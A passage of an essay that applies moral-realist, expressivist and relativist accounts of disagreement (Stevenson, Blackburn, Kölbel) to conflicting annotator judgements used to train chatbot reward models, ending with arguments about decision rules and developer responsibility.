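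All these versions assume that an answer is correct or incorrect regardless of the vote. That is plausible for a medicine's dose and for what suits a particular person, but it is disputed for moral questions.

### Would moral facts make dissenters wrong?

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. People have long cited disagreement as evidence against this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) quotes the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature because people differ about what is good. Disagreement alone does not establish that, since people also disagree about matters of fact, such as who is president.

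If moral realism is true, at least one side may be wrong when annotators disagree about a moral question. But realism does not imply that every question annotators face has an objective answer. Enoch describes realism in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism* as the claim that there are some objective moral truths, which allows other values to depend on people's attitudes. A realist can think that cruelty to dogs is objectively wrong but that the best length for an answer is a matter of taste.

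Realism also doesn't imply that the minority is wrong or that errors are random. When Thurstone asked students which nationalities they would rather associate with, prejudice lowered some groups' scores. A realist who thinks that prejudice is wrong would say that many students made the same moral mistake. A larger class from the same background would have repeated it, and the students who dissented may have been right.

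Subjectivists hold that moral claims are claims about people's attitudes. In the simplest version, "this is good" means "I desire this". Charles Stevenson objected in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937) that this leaves people with nothing to disagree about, because if one person says "I desire this" and another replies "I don't", both can be telling the truth. Under this definition, annotators can be wrong only about their own desires.

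Another version defines "good" as what most people approve of. Stevenson wrote that someone could then prove a moral claim roughly "by taking a vote". He imagined a munitions maker who insists that war is good. If the man meant only that most people approve of war, a survey showing the opposite would settle the argument. But he could accept the survey and argue even harder, because he wants to change people's attitudes. Stevenson also considered defining "good" as what most people would approve of if they knew all about it. He objected that this still makes a count of opinions the final test, and so assumes democratic ideals that an opponent might reject.

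His objection also applies to treating a reward model's score as a measure of how good an answer is. The score summarises what annotators chose, and someone who accepts that most of them preferred A can still ask whether A is better.

### Disagreement in attitude

Stevenson's view was an early form of expressivism, the theory that moral judgements mainly express attitudes, such as approval, instead of describing facts. To explain how people can disagree without contradicting each other about any fact, he distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* gives his example of two people who want to dine together, one at a restaurant with music and the other at a quiet one. They may agree about what every restaurant is like, but they cannot both have what they want.

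Most moral disputes involve both kinds of disagreement. In another of his examples, a union wants higher wages and a company opposes them. The two sides may disagree about how much living costs have risen, which they could check. If they agreed on every such fact and still wanted different wages, the moral issue would remain. The issue would end if they came to want the same thing, even if they still disagreed about some facts.

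Stevenson also described cases in which people merely differ, because they have no sufficient reason to bring their attitudes into line. Two diners with different tastes who eat separately have no dispute to resolve. Two annotators who like answers of different lengths are usually in the same position, since they never meet and neither needs the other to change. Their preferences conflict in practice when a developer trains one chatbot to give both of them answers of the same length.

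The British philosopher Simon Blackburn tried to show that people can be mistaken about morality even if moral judgements express attitudes. His position, quasi-realism, aims to preserve ordinary talk of moral truth and error without assuming moral facts. Ridge, in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, explains how Blackburn interprets the sentence "I believe this, but I might be mistaken". On this reading, the speaker worries that some improvement, such as learning more or thinking more clearly, would lead them to give up the belief.

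An annotator might approve of a joke about a politician's speech and then learn that the politician has a speech disorder. If they would then withdraw their approval, Blackburn's account lets them call their original judgement a mistake. Averaging in judgements from more people who didn't know about the disorder would not have corrected it.

Egan's *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007) raises a difficulty for Blackburn's account. Some people's moral views might survive every change that they would count as an improvement, and still be wrong. Egan argues that, on Blackburn's account, I can think other people are fundamentally wrong in this way but cannot think it of myself. Blackburn and Ridge have defended quasi-realism against the objection, and philosophers still disagree about it.

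Rejecting moral facts does not make every label correct. Annotators can still believe a false claim about vets, misread an answer, or choose one they would reject if they thought more carefully. Even an annotator who has made no mistake does not have the right to decide for everyone else. An expressivist can also oppose a cruel preference that its holder would never give up, but that opposition is the expressivist's own moral judgement, which the dataset can neither confirm nor refute.

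### Can two people disagree without either being at fault?

Many people think disagreements about taste can be faultless. In *Faultless Disagreement* (2003), the philosopher Max Kölbel defines a faultless disagreement as one in which one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. For example, Olivia thinks Matisse was a better artist than Picasso, and Felicity thinks he was not. Both have studied the paintings carefully.

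Kölbel then gives a short argument that this is impossible. If Matisse was better, Felicity believes something untrue, and if he wasn't, Olivia does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them has made a mistake. The argument works for any claim, including the claim that sardines are tasty.

A realist can accept the conclusion and say that either Olivia or Felicity is wrong, even if nobody can find out which. Some realists add that both may have considered the evidence properly, so neither did anything they shouldn't have. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* (2013) defends a similar position about morality, where "fault" means a failure in how someone formed a belief, so one of two blameless people can still be wrong. Kölbel finds it puzzling that a flawless method could lead to a false belief when the person has overlooked nothing.

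A subjectivist would say that Olivia and Felicity are not disagreeing, because each is reporting her own taste. Kölbel objects that people distinguish between what they like and what is good. Someone who prefers Matisse on Monday may study more paintings and change their mind by Wednesday. They may then say that they were wrong on Monday to think Matisse better, though they did prefer him at the time. If "Matisse is better" meant the same as "I prefer Matisse", they could not say that the first was false on Monday and the second true.

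Kölbel's solution is to make truth relative to a perspective. A mistake is then a belief that is untrue from the believer's own perspective. People's perspectives can differ on matters of taste but not on how many chairs are in a room. Even so, some disagreements about taste involve error. For example, someone may think one film star prettier than another only because they have forgotten what the second looked like.

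Two annotators who choose differently have not contradicted each other if the form asks "Which answer do you prefer?", but they may have if it asks "Which answer is better?" In either case, a developer may not need to settle the philosophical dispute before deciding which annotators to keep, because Kölbel and the more moderate realists agree that two people can reach opposite judgements of taste without either having been careless. A difference between two annotators' answers is therefore no reason to mark one of them as unreliable.

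Assuming that all disagreement is faultless would be a mistake too. Kölbel discusses an argument by the philosopher Huw Price that people exchange reasons partly because they take disagreement as a sign that someone is wrong. Sodoma (2021), in *Moral Relativism, Metalinguistic Negotiation, and the Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, raises a related problem for moral relativists. If moral disagreements between communities are always faultless, encountering one gives nobody a reason to reconsider. If OpenAI's researchers had assumed that nobody was wrong about the summaries they disagreed on, they would have had less reason to hold the discussions that brought their judgements closer together.

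### One chatbot has to act

Developers can defend a single score without claiming that it measures a shared utility or a moral fact. When a user asks how to punish a dog, a chatbot cannot both decline and describe how to smack the dog, and declining is also a choice that some people will dislike. Training therefore needs some way to rank the possible answers. Using several reward models doesn't remove this need, because someone still has to decide how much weight each one gets. Coyne makes the same point about his own proposal to judge different qualities separately.

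A town with room for one bridge has to choose a site even if the residents have no common interest in where it goes. This need to choose is a strong argument for having a decision rule, but it does not make the residents who wanted another site mistaken or show that any particular rule is fair. Majority rule, average utility and the Bradley–Terry fit can rank the same answers differently.

People consider majority rule fair partly because those who lose one vote may win the next. Coyne notes that this defence works best when a group votes on a range of issues. Suppose a panel decides ten questions, each by 60–40. If a new random 40% lose each time, people lose four votes on average, and only about one person in 10,000 loses all ten. If the questions all concern the length of answers, the same 40% may lose every time. A reward model trained on those votes would repeat that result across millions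 of conversations.

The argument from necessity also covers fewer cases than it appears to. A chatbot can give short answers to one user and long answers to another, just as diners can choose different restaurants if they don't need to eat together. A common rule is easier to justify when an answer could harm someone outside the conversation. If a user asks how to poison a neighbour's dog, the user's preference does not cancel the neighbour's interest in the answer.

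For tone and style, Coyne thinks developers may often impose their own preferences, since the product is theirs and their reputation depends on it. A company could decide that its chatbot should sound formal and hire annotators to apply that policy, while remaining responsible for it. An annotator who rated a chatty answer higher would then have misapplied the policy, though their taste would not be mistaken.

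Coyne calls it misattribution when a company selects annotators who agree with its staff and then describes the result as the public's choice. Coyne warns that this can make the annotators seem responsible for harm when most of the responsibility still lies with the designers. A company that presents its score as a decision has to explain who took part, how it counted their choices and what the people who lost can do about it, which it cannot do by collecting more labels.
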